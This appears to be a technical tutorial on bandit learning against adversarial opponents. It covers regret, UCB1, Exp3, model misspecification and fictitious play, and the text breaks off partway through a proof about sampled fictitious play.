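# Bandit learning against opponents that look stochastic but are adversarial

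## Bandit problems, regret and the kinds of opponent

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of actions in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines wants to know which one pays best, but finding out means spending coins on machines that may pay less. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. Bandit problems now also include choosing which advertisement to show, how to lay out a website, and which route to send network packets along.

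Nearly all the theory below assumes either that a fixed random mechanism produces the payoffs or that an adversary sets them however it likes. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, treat these as two extreme cases, each with its own algorithm. The difficult opponent is one that behaves like the random mechanism for as long as that benefits it and then stops.

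### The protocol

There are $K$ arms (the actions) and $T$ rounds. In each round $t$:

1. The learner picks an arm $I_t$, possibly at random.
2. At the same time, the opponent sets a payoff $x_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1 for every arm $i$.
3. The learner receives $x_{I_t,t}$ and sees that one number.

Step 3, usually called bandit feedback, makes this a bandit problem. With full information, the learner would see the whole list $x_{1,t},\dots,x_{K,t}$ at the end of the round. "Opponent" here means whatever sets the payoffs, which could be a rival player or a crowd of website visitors.

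Much of the literature uses losses $\ell_{i,t} = 1 - x_{i,t}$ instead of payoffs. This only flips the sign of the difference between two arms' totals, so most results carry over directly. Bounds that scale with the best arm's total are the exception, because an arm with a small total loss has a large total payoff.

### A repeated game is a bandit problem

Suppose the learner and an opponent play the same small game over and over. The learner picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and the entry is the learner's payoff:

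| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This becomes a bandit problem if each row is an arm. If the opponent plays column $j_t$ in round $t$, then arm $i$ has payoff $x_{i,t} = M(i, j_t)$, where $M$ is the table. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the same construction with costs. The learner needs to know only the number of rows and the range of the payoffs, not the table or the opponent's move. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the idea to Baños, who in 1968 studied players who see only their own payoffs in an unknown game. This is exactly the bandit problem with an opponent who can react, though no one connected the two for decades.

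If the opponent plays A with probability 0.75 in every round, independently of everything else, arm 1 has an average reward of $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$ and arm 2 has an average reward of 0.45. The learner then faces the equivalent of two slot machines with fixed odds and a gap of $\Delta = 0.2$ between their average rewards. This holds even if the opponent is a scheming person, because the mixed strategy is fixed.

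The equivalence no longer holds if the opponent changes the mix. When the probability of A is 0.25, the average reward is 0.35 for arm 1 and 0.55 for arm 2. The gap is the same size as before, but arm 2 is now the better arm.

### Three kinds of opponent

A **stochastic opponent** draws each arm's payoffs independently from a fixed distribution. The player who always uses A with probability 0.75 is an example.

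An **oblivious adversary** can choose any payoffs, but it fixes them all before round 1, so the learner's actions can't affect them. For example, with $T = 10{,}000$, the opponent might draw all its moves in advance, playing A with probability 0.75 in each of the first 4,000 rounds and 0.25 in each of the other 6,000. Slivkins distinguishes adversaries that choose one definite table of payoffs from those that draw the table at random. If the random kind is included, a stochastic opponent is a simple special case of an oblivious adversary.

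An **adaptive adversary** chooses payoffs after seeing the learner's past choices. In the game above, suppose the opponent plays B if the learner last played arm 1, and A if the learner last played arm 2. A learner who always plays arm 1 gets 0.2 per round, and one who always plays arm 2 gets 0.4. A learner who alternates gets 0.8 and 0.6 in turn, an average of 0.7. Slivkins gives less hostile examples of adaptive environments, such as shoppers who try a product at a discount, grow to like it, and later pay full price.

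The distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters only if the learner randomises, because an adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm can simulate it and fix a bad table of losses before the first round. In an example from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the adversary gives loss 1 in each round to the arm the algorithm is about to play and loss 0 to one other arm, always arm 1 or arm 2. The algorithm loses $T$ in total, while either arm 1 or arm 2 loses at most $T/2$, so the regret is at least $T/2$. Any algorithm with a useful guarantee against adversaries must therefore randomise.

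### Regret, expected regret and pseudo-regret

Regret compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight:

$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T x_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^T x_{I_t,t}.$$

Against the oblivious adversary that switches after 4,000 rounds, arm 1 earns on average $2{,}600 + 2{,}100 = 4{,}700$ over the whole run, and arm 2 earns $1{,}800 + 3{,}300 = 5{,}100$. A learner that plays arm 1 throughout has a regret of about 400. A learner that moves from arm 1 to arm 2 when the adversary switches earns about 5,900, for a regret of about $-800$. Regret can be negative because the learner can change arms, while the benchmark is the total for a single arm.

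Since the learner, and perhaps the opponent, uses randomness, $R_T$ is a random quantity, and there are two ways to average it. Expected regret is the plain average, $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$. Pseudo-regret moves the maximum outside:

$$\bar R_T = \max_i \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T x_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^T x_{I_t,t}\right].$$

Expected regret compares the learner with whichever arm did best in each run, while pseudo-regret uses the same benchmark arm for all runs, so $\bar R_T \le \mathbb{E}[R_T]$.

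Against a stochastic opponent, expected regret and pseudo-regret differ only because of chance. If the opponent in the game above plays A with probability exactly one half, both arms average 0.5 and the pseudo-regret is zero whatever the learner does. One arm will still usually finish ahead by chance, which makes the expected regret about 16 over 10,000 rounds, and this grows like $\sqrt{T}$. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) bounds the difference in the stochastic case by $\sqrt{\tfrac12 T \ln K}$, which is about 59 here. No learner can reduce this noise, so the $\log T$ guarantees for stochastic opponents are nearly always stated for pseudo-regret.

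With an adaptive adversary the two can differ by a constant amount per round. Suppose the opponent looks at the learner's first move and then freezes: B forever if it was arm 1, A forever if it was arm 2. The learner tosses a fair coin every round. Ignoring round 1, there are two cases:

- The learner opened with arm 1. The opponent plays B, arm 2 pays 0.6, and the learner averages 0.4.
- The learner opened with arm 2. The opponent plays A, arm 1 pays 0.8, and the learner averages 0.6.

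Either way the regret is 0.2 per round, or about 2,000 over the whole run. But averaged over the two cases, the reward per round is 0.5 for each arm and for the learner, so the pseudo-regret is roughly zero. Pseudo-regret doesn't reflect the learner's poor performance in both cases because which arm would have been better depends on the learner's own first toss.

An oblivious adversary could toss a coin to choose between the same two plans, and this learner's regret figures would be identical. But against an oblivious adversary, a pseudo-regret bound that holds for every payoff table also bounds expected regret. For any fixed table, such as "A forever", the best arm is fixed, so the two measures are equal. Averaging over tables then gives the same bound on expected regret. This argument fails when the table depends on the learner's draws, because the table can't be held fixed while averaging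 over them.

This can matter for good algorithms too. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, attribute it to negative regret. An algorithm's average regret may be low because many runs with negative regret, in which it beats every fixed arm, offset a few with very high regret. An adaptive adversary can detect the good runs and eliminate their gains.

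There is a deeper problem with reacting opponents, and it affects all three definitions. Go back to the opponent who answers the previous move, and let the learner always play arm 2. The opponent always plays A, and in column A arm 1 would have paid 0.8, so the learner's regret is 0.4 per round. But a learner who had actually played arm 1 throughout would have met column B every time and earned 0.2. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret as the repair, which counts how the opponent would have reacted. In games there is also a benchmark that avoids the counterfactual, Nash regret, which measures the learner's shortfall from $T$ times the value of the game. (The value here is 0.5, which the learner can secure on average by playing arm 1 a quarter of the time.)

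### UCB1

UCB1 is the standard algorithm for stochastic opponents, and it comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Play each arm once. From then on, give each arm the index

$$\bar x_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the arm's average payoff so far and $n_i$ is how often the learner has played it, and play the arm with the highest index. The second term is the width of a confidence interval, so the rule ranks arms by how good they could plausibly be. An arm gets another try either because it has paid well or because the learner has little data on it. Now take an arm whose mean falls short of the best by $\Delta$. Unless one of the confidence intervals fails, which is rare, this arm can win only while its width is at least $\Delta/2$, meaning for its first $8 \ln T/\Delta^2$ plays or so. Each play costs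 $\Delta$, so the arm contributes at most about $8 \ln T / \Delta$ to the pseudo-regret, plus a small constant. For the opponent who plays A with probability 0.75, that comes to about 369 over 10,000 rounds. Always playing the wrong arm would cost 2,000.

The proof requires payoffs in $[0,1]$ and, for each arm, a mean that stays the same given that arm's past payoffs. This is weaker than full independence, and it allows the two arms' payoffs to depend on each other, as they do in the matrix game, where one column determines both. Without the constant mean, the guarantee no longer holds, and Bubeck and Slivkins note that UCB1's regret against an adversary can grow linearly in $T$.

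### Exp3

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) introduced Exp3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The learner draws each arm from a probability distribution $p_t$ and sees only that arm's loss, but it has to update its estimates for all the arms. It uses importance-weighted estimates, in which the chosen arm's estimated loss is its observed loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and every other arm's is zero.

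$$\hat\ell_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \ell_{i,t}/p_{i,t} & \text{if } I_t = i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If an arm has probability 0.1 and loss 0.3, the estimate is 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.3. The estimate is right on average for every arm, including those the learner didn't play. The learner then adds up each arm's estimates and sets the next probability of arm $i$ proportional to $\exp(-\eta \hat L_{i,t})$, where $\hat L_{i,t}$ is the arm's running total and $\eta$ controls how fast the learner reacts.

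In the simplified version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse, the pseudo-regret is at most $\eta K T/2 + \ln K/\eta$. The first term comes from noise in the estimates, and the second from starting with no preference among the arms. The best $\eta$ makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, or about 167 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. With full information the comparable rate is $\sqrt{T \log K}$, so seeing one payoff per round instead of all $K$ increases the rate by a factor of roughly $\sqrt K$.

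Exp3 requires bounded payoffs and an opponent who sets them before seeing the learner's current random choice of arm, but the mean payoffs can change over time. The variance of Exp3's payoff estimates is of order $1/p_{i,t}$, which becomes very large for arms the learner rarely plays, so single runs can differ greatly from the average. The variant Exp3.P adds an upward bias to the estimates and keeps every arm's probability above a floor. Its expected regret has a bound of the same order, even against an adaptive adversary.

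### Comparing the two rates

Against a stochastic opponent, UCB1's $\log T$ guarantee is smaller than the $\sqrt T$ guarantee only when $T$ is large enough. With a gap of 0.2, the upper bounds on regret are 369 for UCB1 and 167 for the $\sqrt T$ guarantee at 10,000 rounds, and about 553 and 1,665 at a million. The UCB1 bound is loose, though. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that narrower confidence widths and a finer analysis bring its leading term close to $\ln T/(2\Delta)$, which is about 23 at 10,000 rounds.

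A $\log T$ bound holds for fixed distributions as $T$ grows, whereas the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate holds at each $T$, even against payoffs that depend on $T$. If the gap can shrink to about $\sqrt{K/T}$, every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ against some stochastic opponent, because the arms are too close to tell apart in the time available. UCB1's advantage is therefore against stochastic opponents whose arms differ clearly.

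### Misspecification

In statistics, a model is misspecified when the true source of the data lies outside the set of possibilities the model allows. For a bandit learner that assumes a stochastic opponent, that set contains every way of assigning one fixed distribution to each arm, with independent draws from round to round. The learner uses the payoffs to narrow down which assignment is true, but if the model is misspecified, no assignment in the set is true.

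The set includes any opponent who plays a fixed mixed strategy, however strange the strategy or hostile the intent, but not the opponent who switches after 4,000 rounds or the one who responds to the previous move. Exp3 can't be misspecified in this sense because it has no model of how payoffs arise.

A false model doesn't always lead to high regret. If the opponent in the example drifts from playing A with probability 0.75 down to 0.65, the means change and the independent-draws model is wrong, but arm 1 is still better (0.59 against 0.47) and a learner who believes the model still prefers it. The switch to 0.25 does cause high regret. For the first 4,000 rounds, the payoffs from the opponent that switches have exactly the same distribution as those from a truly stochastic one, so the learner can't use the early data to tell them apart.

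## What it costs to treat an adversarial opponent as stochastic

The simplest way to act on the stochastic assumption is to try each arm for a while, then spend the rest of the game playing the one that did best. This strategy, called explore-then-commit, works well against fixed distributions, where the learner can estimate beforehand how much reward it will lose by testing.

### A learner that commits too early

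A learner plays 10,000 rounds with two arms, A and B (these letters now refer to arms, not the opponent's columns). Arm A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Arm B gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with an average of 0.375 for the first 2,000 rounds and 0.625 after that. The opponent chooses this plan in advance, so it is an oblivious adversary. The learner plays each arm 500 times, then commits to the one with the higher average reward so far.

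After 1,000 rounds A looks better, and this isn't a fluke. The chance that B averages 0.5 or more over 500 plays is below one in a million. The learner estimates a gap of about 0.125, which is correct at that point. If the opponent really were stochastic, the only regret would come from the 500 plays of B, at $500 \times 0.125 = 62.5$. What happens instead, on average, is this:

| | A throughout | B throughout | The learner |
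|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–1,000 | 500 | 375 | 437.5 |
| Rounds 1,001–2,000 | 500 | 375 | 500 |
| Rounds 2,001–10,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,750 | 4,937.5 |

The regret is 812.5, 13 times the amount expected under the stochastic model. The learner can't detect this from its own payoffs, because from round 1,001 on it receives 0.5 per round, exactly as predicted. It could detect the change only by playing B more, but under the stochastic model those plays seem pointless.

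The opponent has to time the change well. If the change comes right after the learner commits, the regret is 1,062.5. Each round of delay lowers B's total, and therefore the regret, by 0.25 until the halfway point, where both arms total 5,000 and the regret is back to 62.5. If the change comes later than that, A is still the best arm in hindsight, so the learner's forecast turns out right even though its model is false.

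The regret grows linearly with $T$. If the testing period and the time of the change grow in proportion to $T$, the regret is 8.125% of $T$, or 8,125 at 100,000 rounds. If both stay fixed, the regret is $0.125\,T - 437.5$, or about 12,060 at 100,000 rounds, while the regret expected against a stochastic opponent is still 62.5. Longer testing isn't much of a remedy. With 10,000 rounds, the test has to run until halfway before this trick stops working, which takes 2,500 plays of B and incurs a regret of 312.5 even if the opponent really is stochastic.

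UCB1 would do much better on this sequence. It keeps trying B because B's confidence interval widens while the learner plays A, and by round 2,000 it has tried B roughly 300 times. Once B's rewards increase, each play of B tends to raise its index, and UCB1 soon switches to B. A rough calculation puts its total reward near 5,900, which is more than either arm would yield if played in every round, so its regret is negative. But continued exploration alone does not make a learner safe against an opponent that knows its algorithm.

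### Why any deterministic learner can be beaten

With two arms, an opponent who simulates a deterministic learner can assign reward 0 to the arm the learner is about to play and reward 1 to the other. Over $T$ rounds, the learner earns nothing, while one of the arms has a total reward of at least $T/2$.

Regret can be larger with more arms. With $K$ arms, the opponent gives a reward of 1 to all arms but one in each round, so the best arm earns at least $(1 - 1/K)\,T$. Slivkins states the same result using costs instead of rewards, with a total cost of $T$ for the algorithm and at most $T/K$ for the best arm. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) credits the impossibility result to Cover and points out that UCB is deterministic, so its guarantee against stochastic opponents doesn't carry over to adversarial ones.

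An opponent can hold UCB1 to zero reward with a simple sequence fixed before the game starts. Arm 1's rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and arm 2's are 1, 0, 1, 0. If UCB1 breaks ties in favour of arm 1, it plays arm 1 first and gets 0, then plays arm 2 and gets 0. Both averages are then 0, so each arm's index is just the width of its confidence interval, which is larger for the arm with fewer plays. UCB1 therefore keeps alternating between the arms and earns nothing over 10,000 rounds, while always playing either arm would have earned 5,000.

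A stochastic opponent whose two arms always give zero reward would produce the same data. So the stochastic model fits all of UCB1's observations perfectly, and the regret computed under it is zero.

In a repeated game the opponent can't set payoffs at will, but a version of the attack still works. In the earlier game, arm 1 pays 0.8 or 0.2 and arm 2 pays 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the column. The opponent predicts UCB1's move and picks the column that is worse for it. Arm 1 then pays 0.2 whenever UCB1 plays it and arm 2 pays 0.4, so UCB1 plays arm 2 in most rounds and earns about 3,900 over 10,000 rounds. Playing arm 1 every round would have earned about 7,800 against the same columns, and a learner who mixed the two arms in the right proportions could have secured 5,000 on average.

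The $T/2$ figure is a worst case. To guarantee it, the opponent must know the algorithm, including how it breaks ties. But UCB1 is published, and payoffs that alternate between two arms are regular enough to occur by accident.

### What randomising changes

The attack depends on knowing the learner's next move. Against a randomised learner, the opponent may know the probability of each arm, but it has to set the payoffs before the draw. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe randomisation as a way to surprise the adversary. If the learner chooses between two arms by tossing a fair coin in every round, and the opponent sets one payoff to 0 and the other to 1, the learner earns 0.5 per round on average, whichever arm gets the 1. On the alternating table that defeated UCB1, this learner earns 5,000 on average, the same as it would by playing either arm throughout.

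Choosing between the arms by coin toss in every round also gives regret linear in $T$. With a fixed gap of 0.125, the expected regret is 0.0625 per round. The learner has to move probability towards the arms that have done well without becoming predictable, and Exp3 does both. Suppose it plays one arm with probability 0.9 and the opponent sets that arm's payoff to 0. This lowers the learner's expected payoff in that round, but it also lowers the arm's total and raises its estimated loss, so Exp3 shifts away from it. To keep hurting the learner, the opponent has to keep giving low payoffs to whichever arm Exp3 is currently most likely to play, and then no single arm can finish far ahead. This is why Exp3's $\sqrt T$ guarantee can hold against every oblivious adversary.

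Some algorithms, such as ε-greedy, randomise too little for this to work. ε-greedy plays the arm with the best record so far, except that with probability $\varepsilon_t$ it picks an arm uniformly at random. Suppose there are two arms, $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$, and an adaptive adversary gives reward 0 to the arm with the best record and 1 to the other. The learner gets a reward only when a random pick lands on the other arm, which has probability $1/(2\sqrt t)$. Its expected total over 10,000 rounds is about 100, while some fixed arm would give at least 5,000.

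Thompson sampling, the method from Thompson's 1933 paper, has a similar weakness. It draws an average reward for each arm from that arm's current posterior distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw, so its choices become nearly deterministic once those distributions are narrow. Zimmert's doctoral thesis gives examples of adversarial environments in which both UCB1 and Thompson sampling have almost linear regret.

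### The price of a slightly wrong model

The stochastic model is badly wrong in these examples. There is also a theory of how smaller errors in the model affect the learner's performance, which comes from problems where the learner can't keep a separate average for each arm.

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees some information before each choice, called the context, such as what a website knows about a visitor. The linear version describes each available arm by a vector $a$ of $d$ features and assumes that its average payoff is $\langle a, \theta\rangle$, a weighted sum of those features. The weights $\theta$ are unknown but the same for all arms, so a payoff from one arm helps the learner estimate the payoffs of the others. LinUCB adapts UCB1 to this setting. It fits $\theta$ by least squares, adds a confidence width to each arm's predicted payoff and plays the arm with the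 highest total.

Let $\mu(a,x)$ be the true average payoff of arm $a$ in context $x$. The model is ε-misspecified if some choice of weights is never off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{a,x} \left|\mu(a,x) - \langle a,\theta\rangle\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

(This $\varepsilon$ is the size of an error and has nothing to do with the one in ε-greedy.) Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is

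$$d\sqrt T + \varepsilon\sqrt d\,T.$$

The $d\sqrt T$ part is the regret from learning $d$ weights from noisy payoffs, and the learner would incur it even if the model were perfect. Its average per round shrinks towards zero. The $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ part adds a fixed amount of regret per round, which more data doesn't reduce. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) calls this part the price of misspecification. The two parts are equal at $T = d/\varepsilon^2$, which is 40,000 rounds when $d = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With these values, and leaving out constants, learning contributes 400 and misspecification 200 at 10,000 rounds, but at a million rounds they contribute 4,000 and 20,000.

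*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) explains why an error of $\varepsilon$ in the model can reduce the reward by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round, rather than $\varepsilon$. A learner with a huge number of arms can try only a few and has to extrapolate to the rest. The mean reward of each arm it tries may differ from the linear prediction by $\varepsilon$. Even if the learner chooses which arms to try as well as possible, the proof allows these errors to grow to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$ in the prediction for an untried arm.

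The lower bound shows that the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ isn't specific to least squares. In $d$ dimensions, exponentially many feature vectors can be nearly orthogonal to one another. Suppose one of these arms has a reward of about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ (less a logarithmic factor) and all the others have a reward of 0. If $\theta$ points towards the good arm, the linear model predicts that arm's reward correctly and is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on the others. This is true whichever arm is the good one, so knowing that the model is nearly right doesn't help the learner find it. Each unsuccessful try rules out only one arm, and the learner loses about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round while it searches. Ordinary supervised learning avoids the extra factor because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A bandit learner seeks out the arm with the highest prediction,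 which may be one where the prediction is wrong.

Only algorithms that allow for the error get the bound above. Lattimore and colleagues show that plain LinUCB can do far worse when the available arms change from round to round. In their example the true weights are $(0.5, -0.5)$, and there are two phases:

- For the first half of the game there is one arm per round, so the learner has no choice. Its features alternate between $(\varepsilon, 0)$ and $(0, \varepsilon)$. The linear model with the true weights would give payoffs of $\varepsilon/2$ and $-\varepsilon/2$, but errors of size $\varepsilon$ turn them into $-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$. LinUCB ends up with weights close to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which have the wrong signs.
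- In the second half the learner chooses between an arm with features $(2, 1)$, which pays 0.5, and an arm with features $(0, 0)$, which pays nothing. LinUCB predicts about $-0.5$ for the good arm, takes the worthless one and loses 0.5 in every remaining round.

This works for any $\varepsilon$ above zero if the game is long enough for LinUCB to become confident. The errors are tiny but larger than the payoffs they distort. An opponent who controls the contexts could do this on purpose, by misleading the learner while the stakes are low and then raising them. Lattimore and colleagues repair LinUCB by adding a term that depends on $\varepsilon$ to its confidence width, which brings the regret back to the usual form but requires the learner to know $\varepsilon$.

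Knowing the misspecification error $\varepsilon$ in advance is a lot to ask, since measuring it seems to require knowing the true payoffs. Foster and colleagues avoid estimating it. They run several copies of one algorithm, each tuned to a different level of misspecification, and use another algorithm to learn which copy does best. The regret is of order $d\sqrt T\log T + \varepsilon_T\sqrt d\,T$ with no prior knowledge of the error. The learner does about as well as if it had known the error, and it loses almost nothing when the model is right. The term linear in $T$ remains, and the lower bound implies that it is unavoidable.

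The $\varepsilon_T$ in this bound is also smaller than $\varepsilon$. It is the root mean square, over all rounds, of the largest error in each round. A model that is off by 0.2 in 1% of rounds and exact in the rest has $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$.

Foster and colleagues assume that $\mu$ doesn't change over time, but they allow an oblivious adversary to choose the contexts. Their analysis therefore also covers a changing opponent if we treat the round number as a context that the model ignores. In the example with arms A and B, the best constant estimate for B is 0.575, which is off by 0.2 for 2,000 rounds and by 0.05 for 8,000, so $\varepsilon_T = 0.1$. With $d = 2$, the misspecification term in the regret bound is about 1,414. But the arms are never more than 0.125 apart, so even a learner who picked the wrong arm in all 10,000 rounds would lose only 1,250, and the bound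 is correct but uninformative. It is informative when the errors are small compared with the gaps between arms, but an opponent who wants to do damage will reverse the order of the arms.

### When a badly wrong model does no harm

The bounds in terms of $\varepsilon$ are for the worst model that is wrong by that amount. Many wrong models are harmless, because the learner only needs to know which arm is best. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, study models whose error on each arm is at most proportional to that arm's gap. Such a model can be far off on bad arms but must be exact on the best one, and unmodified LinUCB still has sublinear regret.

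*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) goes further and allows errors of any size. Its main example has two arms and a single weight $\theta$. The features are 3 and 1, so the model predicts payoffs of $3\theta$ and $\theta$. Suppose the true averages are 20 and 18. The model can't represent these, because its prediction for arm 1 is always three times its prediction for arm 2. Its best fit is off by 8.5, although the true averages differ by only 2.

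The learner still chooses the right arm. Fitting arm 1 alone gives $\theta = 20/3 \approx 6.7$, and fitting arm 2 alone gives $\theta = 18$. The least-squares estimate is a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on how often the learner has played each arm, so it always lies between 6.7 and 18. The model ranks arm 1 first for any positive $\theta$, so the learner chooses arm 1 even though its predicted payoff could be anywhere from 20 to 54.

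The general result needs the following conditions:

- The fitted model ranks the truly best arm first for every possible mix of past plays. Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of payoff averages with this property the robust observation region.
- The true averages lie inside the region and not on its edge, so that small sampling errors don't matter.
- Each arm's average stays fixed, and the noise around it has thin tails.
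- If there are contexts, there are finitely many, each turns up with positive probability, and the ranking condition holds in all of them.

Under these conditions, ε-greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$ has regret of order $\sqrt T$, and LinUCB has regret of order $d\sqrt T$ in the problem without contexts. The ε-greedy bound holds because the observed averages approach the true ones, and once they are inside the region, every greedy choice is correct. Banerjee and Gopalan point out that this bound doesn't depend on the size of the misspecification. The lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues still holds, because it concerns the worst payoffs at a given distance from the model.

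An adversary has no reason to respect these conditions and can easily break them. In the two-arm example, the opponent can change the averages from 20 and 18 to 18 and 20. The estimate of $\theta$ stays positive, so the model still ranks arm 1 first and the learner now loses 2 in nearly every round. Exploring arm 2 more doesn't help, because it only raises the estimate of $\theta$ and therefore the predicted payoff of arm 1. The opponent would do little harm if its changes never made a different arm the best, but the learner can't count on that.

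The condition on contexts fails just as easily. In the example that defeats LinUCB, the arms are one set throughout the first half and another throughout the second, so the contexts aren't random draws from a fixed distribution. An adaptive adversary can also hold ε-greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$, which does so well in this theorem, to about 100 out of 10,000.

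## When maximum likelihood predictions of an opponent fail

The learners in the last section estimated each arm's reward. A learner who knows the payoff table and sees the opponent's moves can instead estimate the opponent's strategy and use it to calculate the rewards. Such a learner has more than bandit feedback, because it can calculate the reward every arm would have given in every past round. Even then, it can match the past frequencies of the opponent's moves almost exactly and still lose every round.

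### Fitting a strategy and responding to it

The learner usually starts with the maximum likelihood estimate of the opponent's strategy, which is the strategy that makes the opponent's past moves most probable. If the learner assumes that the opponent plays column $j$ with a fixed probability $q_j$, and column $j$ has come up $n_j$ times in $n$ rounds, the likelihood is $\prod_j q_j^{n_j}$. This is largest when each $q_j$ equals the observed frequency $n_j/n$. The learner then plays a best response, the arm with the highest expected payoff against those frequencies.

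Game theorists call this fictitious play, and computer scientists call it "follow the leader" because the arm it picks is also the one that would have earned the most so far. A Bayesian learner does nearly the same thing. With the most common prior, it starts from imaginary counts, adds one for each observed move and responds to the resulting proportions, as Ganzfried and Sun (2016) point out in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*.

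If the model is wrong, the estimate still converges to something, as long as the data have a stable long-run distribution $P$. For a candidate distribution $Q$ in the model, the average log-likelihood per round tends to

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log Q(x)] = -H(P) - D(P\,\|\,Q), \qquad D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the same for every candidate $Q$, so maximum likelihood selects the $Q$ with the smallest relative entropy $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. Suppose the opponent plays column A with probability 0.75 for 4,000 rounds and 0.25 for the next 6,000. A model with one fixed probability ends with an estimate near 0.45, which the opponent never used.

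Relative entropy also takes no account of payoffs. Suppose the learner's task is to guess the opponent's column, and it knows before each guess whether the round is ordinary or important:

| | Share of rounds | Opponent plays A | A correct guess pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80% of the time | 0.05 |
| Important | 10% | 20% of the time | 1 |

If the model uses a single probability of A for all rounds, the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.74, so the learner always guesses A and earns 0.056 per round. An estimate of 0.3 would fit the data much worse, but the learner would always guess B and earn 0.089. The learner earns less with the maximum likelihood estimate because it mostly reflects the ordinary rounds, which supply most of the data, while most of the money is in the important rounds. With a separate estimate for each type of round, the learner would earn 0.116.

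Small errors in the prediction do little harm. Ganzfried and Sun show that if payoffs are at most $M$ in size, there are at most $N$ actions, and every predicted probability is within $\epsilon/(MN)$ of the true one, then any given strategy's payoff differs from its predicted payoff by less than $\epsilon$. The best response to the prediction therefore loses less than $2\epsilon$. But this guarantee requires the prediction to be close to the opponent's next play, which a good fit to past play does not ensure.

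### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The learner gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the learner best-responds to the observed frequencies and plays heads when they are tied. The opponent knows this, predicts the learner's next play and shows the other side.

| Round | Heads so far | Tails so far | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
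| 1 | 0 | 0 | heads | tails |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | tails | heads |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | heads | tails |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | tails | heads |

This continues forever. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the estimated probability of heads stays close to one half, and the learner loses every round. It earns nothing, as UCB1 did on the alternating table, even though UCB1 saw only the payoff of the action it chose and this learner sees the payoffs for both heads and tails.

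No fixed probability of heads would fit the data better than one half. The model visibly fails only at predicting payoffs, since it predicts a win in half the rounds.

A more detailed model can still fail if the opponent knows about it. Suppose the learner keeps separate counts of what the opponent does after heads and after tails. If the opponent keeps alternating between tails and heads, the learner soon wins every round. But an opponent that knows about the new model can make three opening moves and then repeat the pattern of two tails, two heads. The counts after heads stay balanced, as do the counts after tails, and the learner again loses every round.

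A model that remembers two moves would predict this sequence, so the opponent would have to find another. But a best response with a fixed rule for ties is a deterministic function of the history, however complex the model is, so the same attack still works and a richer model helps only if the opponent can't simulate it.

### Responding to a random part of the past

The learner can also keep the simple model and randomise the data it uses. In sampled fictitious play, the learner includes each past round with probability 1/2, then best-responds to the opponent's moves in the included rounds. When the opponent's past moves are split almost evenly between heads and tails, chance decides which is ahead in the sample, so the opponent can't predict what the learner will play. If the opponent has played heads much more often, heads is almost always ahead in the sample, and the learner almost always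 plays the best response to heads.

Li and Tewari (2017), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, prove that this is enough to make average regret per round vanish, which ordinary fictitious play fails to do. For $N$ actions the bound is of order $N^2\sqrt{T\log\log T}$, against $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for the best algorithms with full information. (The constants are large. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is more than the largest regret possible.)

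The learner has to toss new coins for the whole history in every round. It could save effort by tossing one coin for each round when it happens and keeping the result, which Li and Tewari call the single-stream version. Against an oblivious adversary this makes no difference to expected regret, because the learner's choice in any given round has the same distribution either way. Against an adaptive adversary the single-stream version can have linear regret. The proof uses two actions and alternates between two kinds of round:

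- In odd rounds both actions pay 0. This leaves the sampled totals unchanged, so the learner's choice in an odd round reveals what it will choose in the next one.
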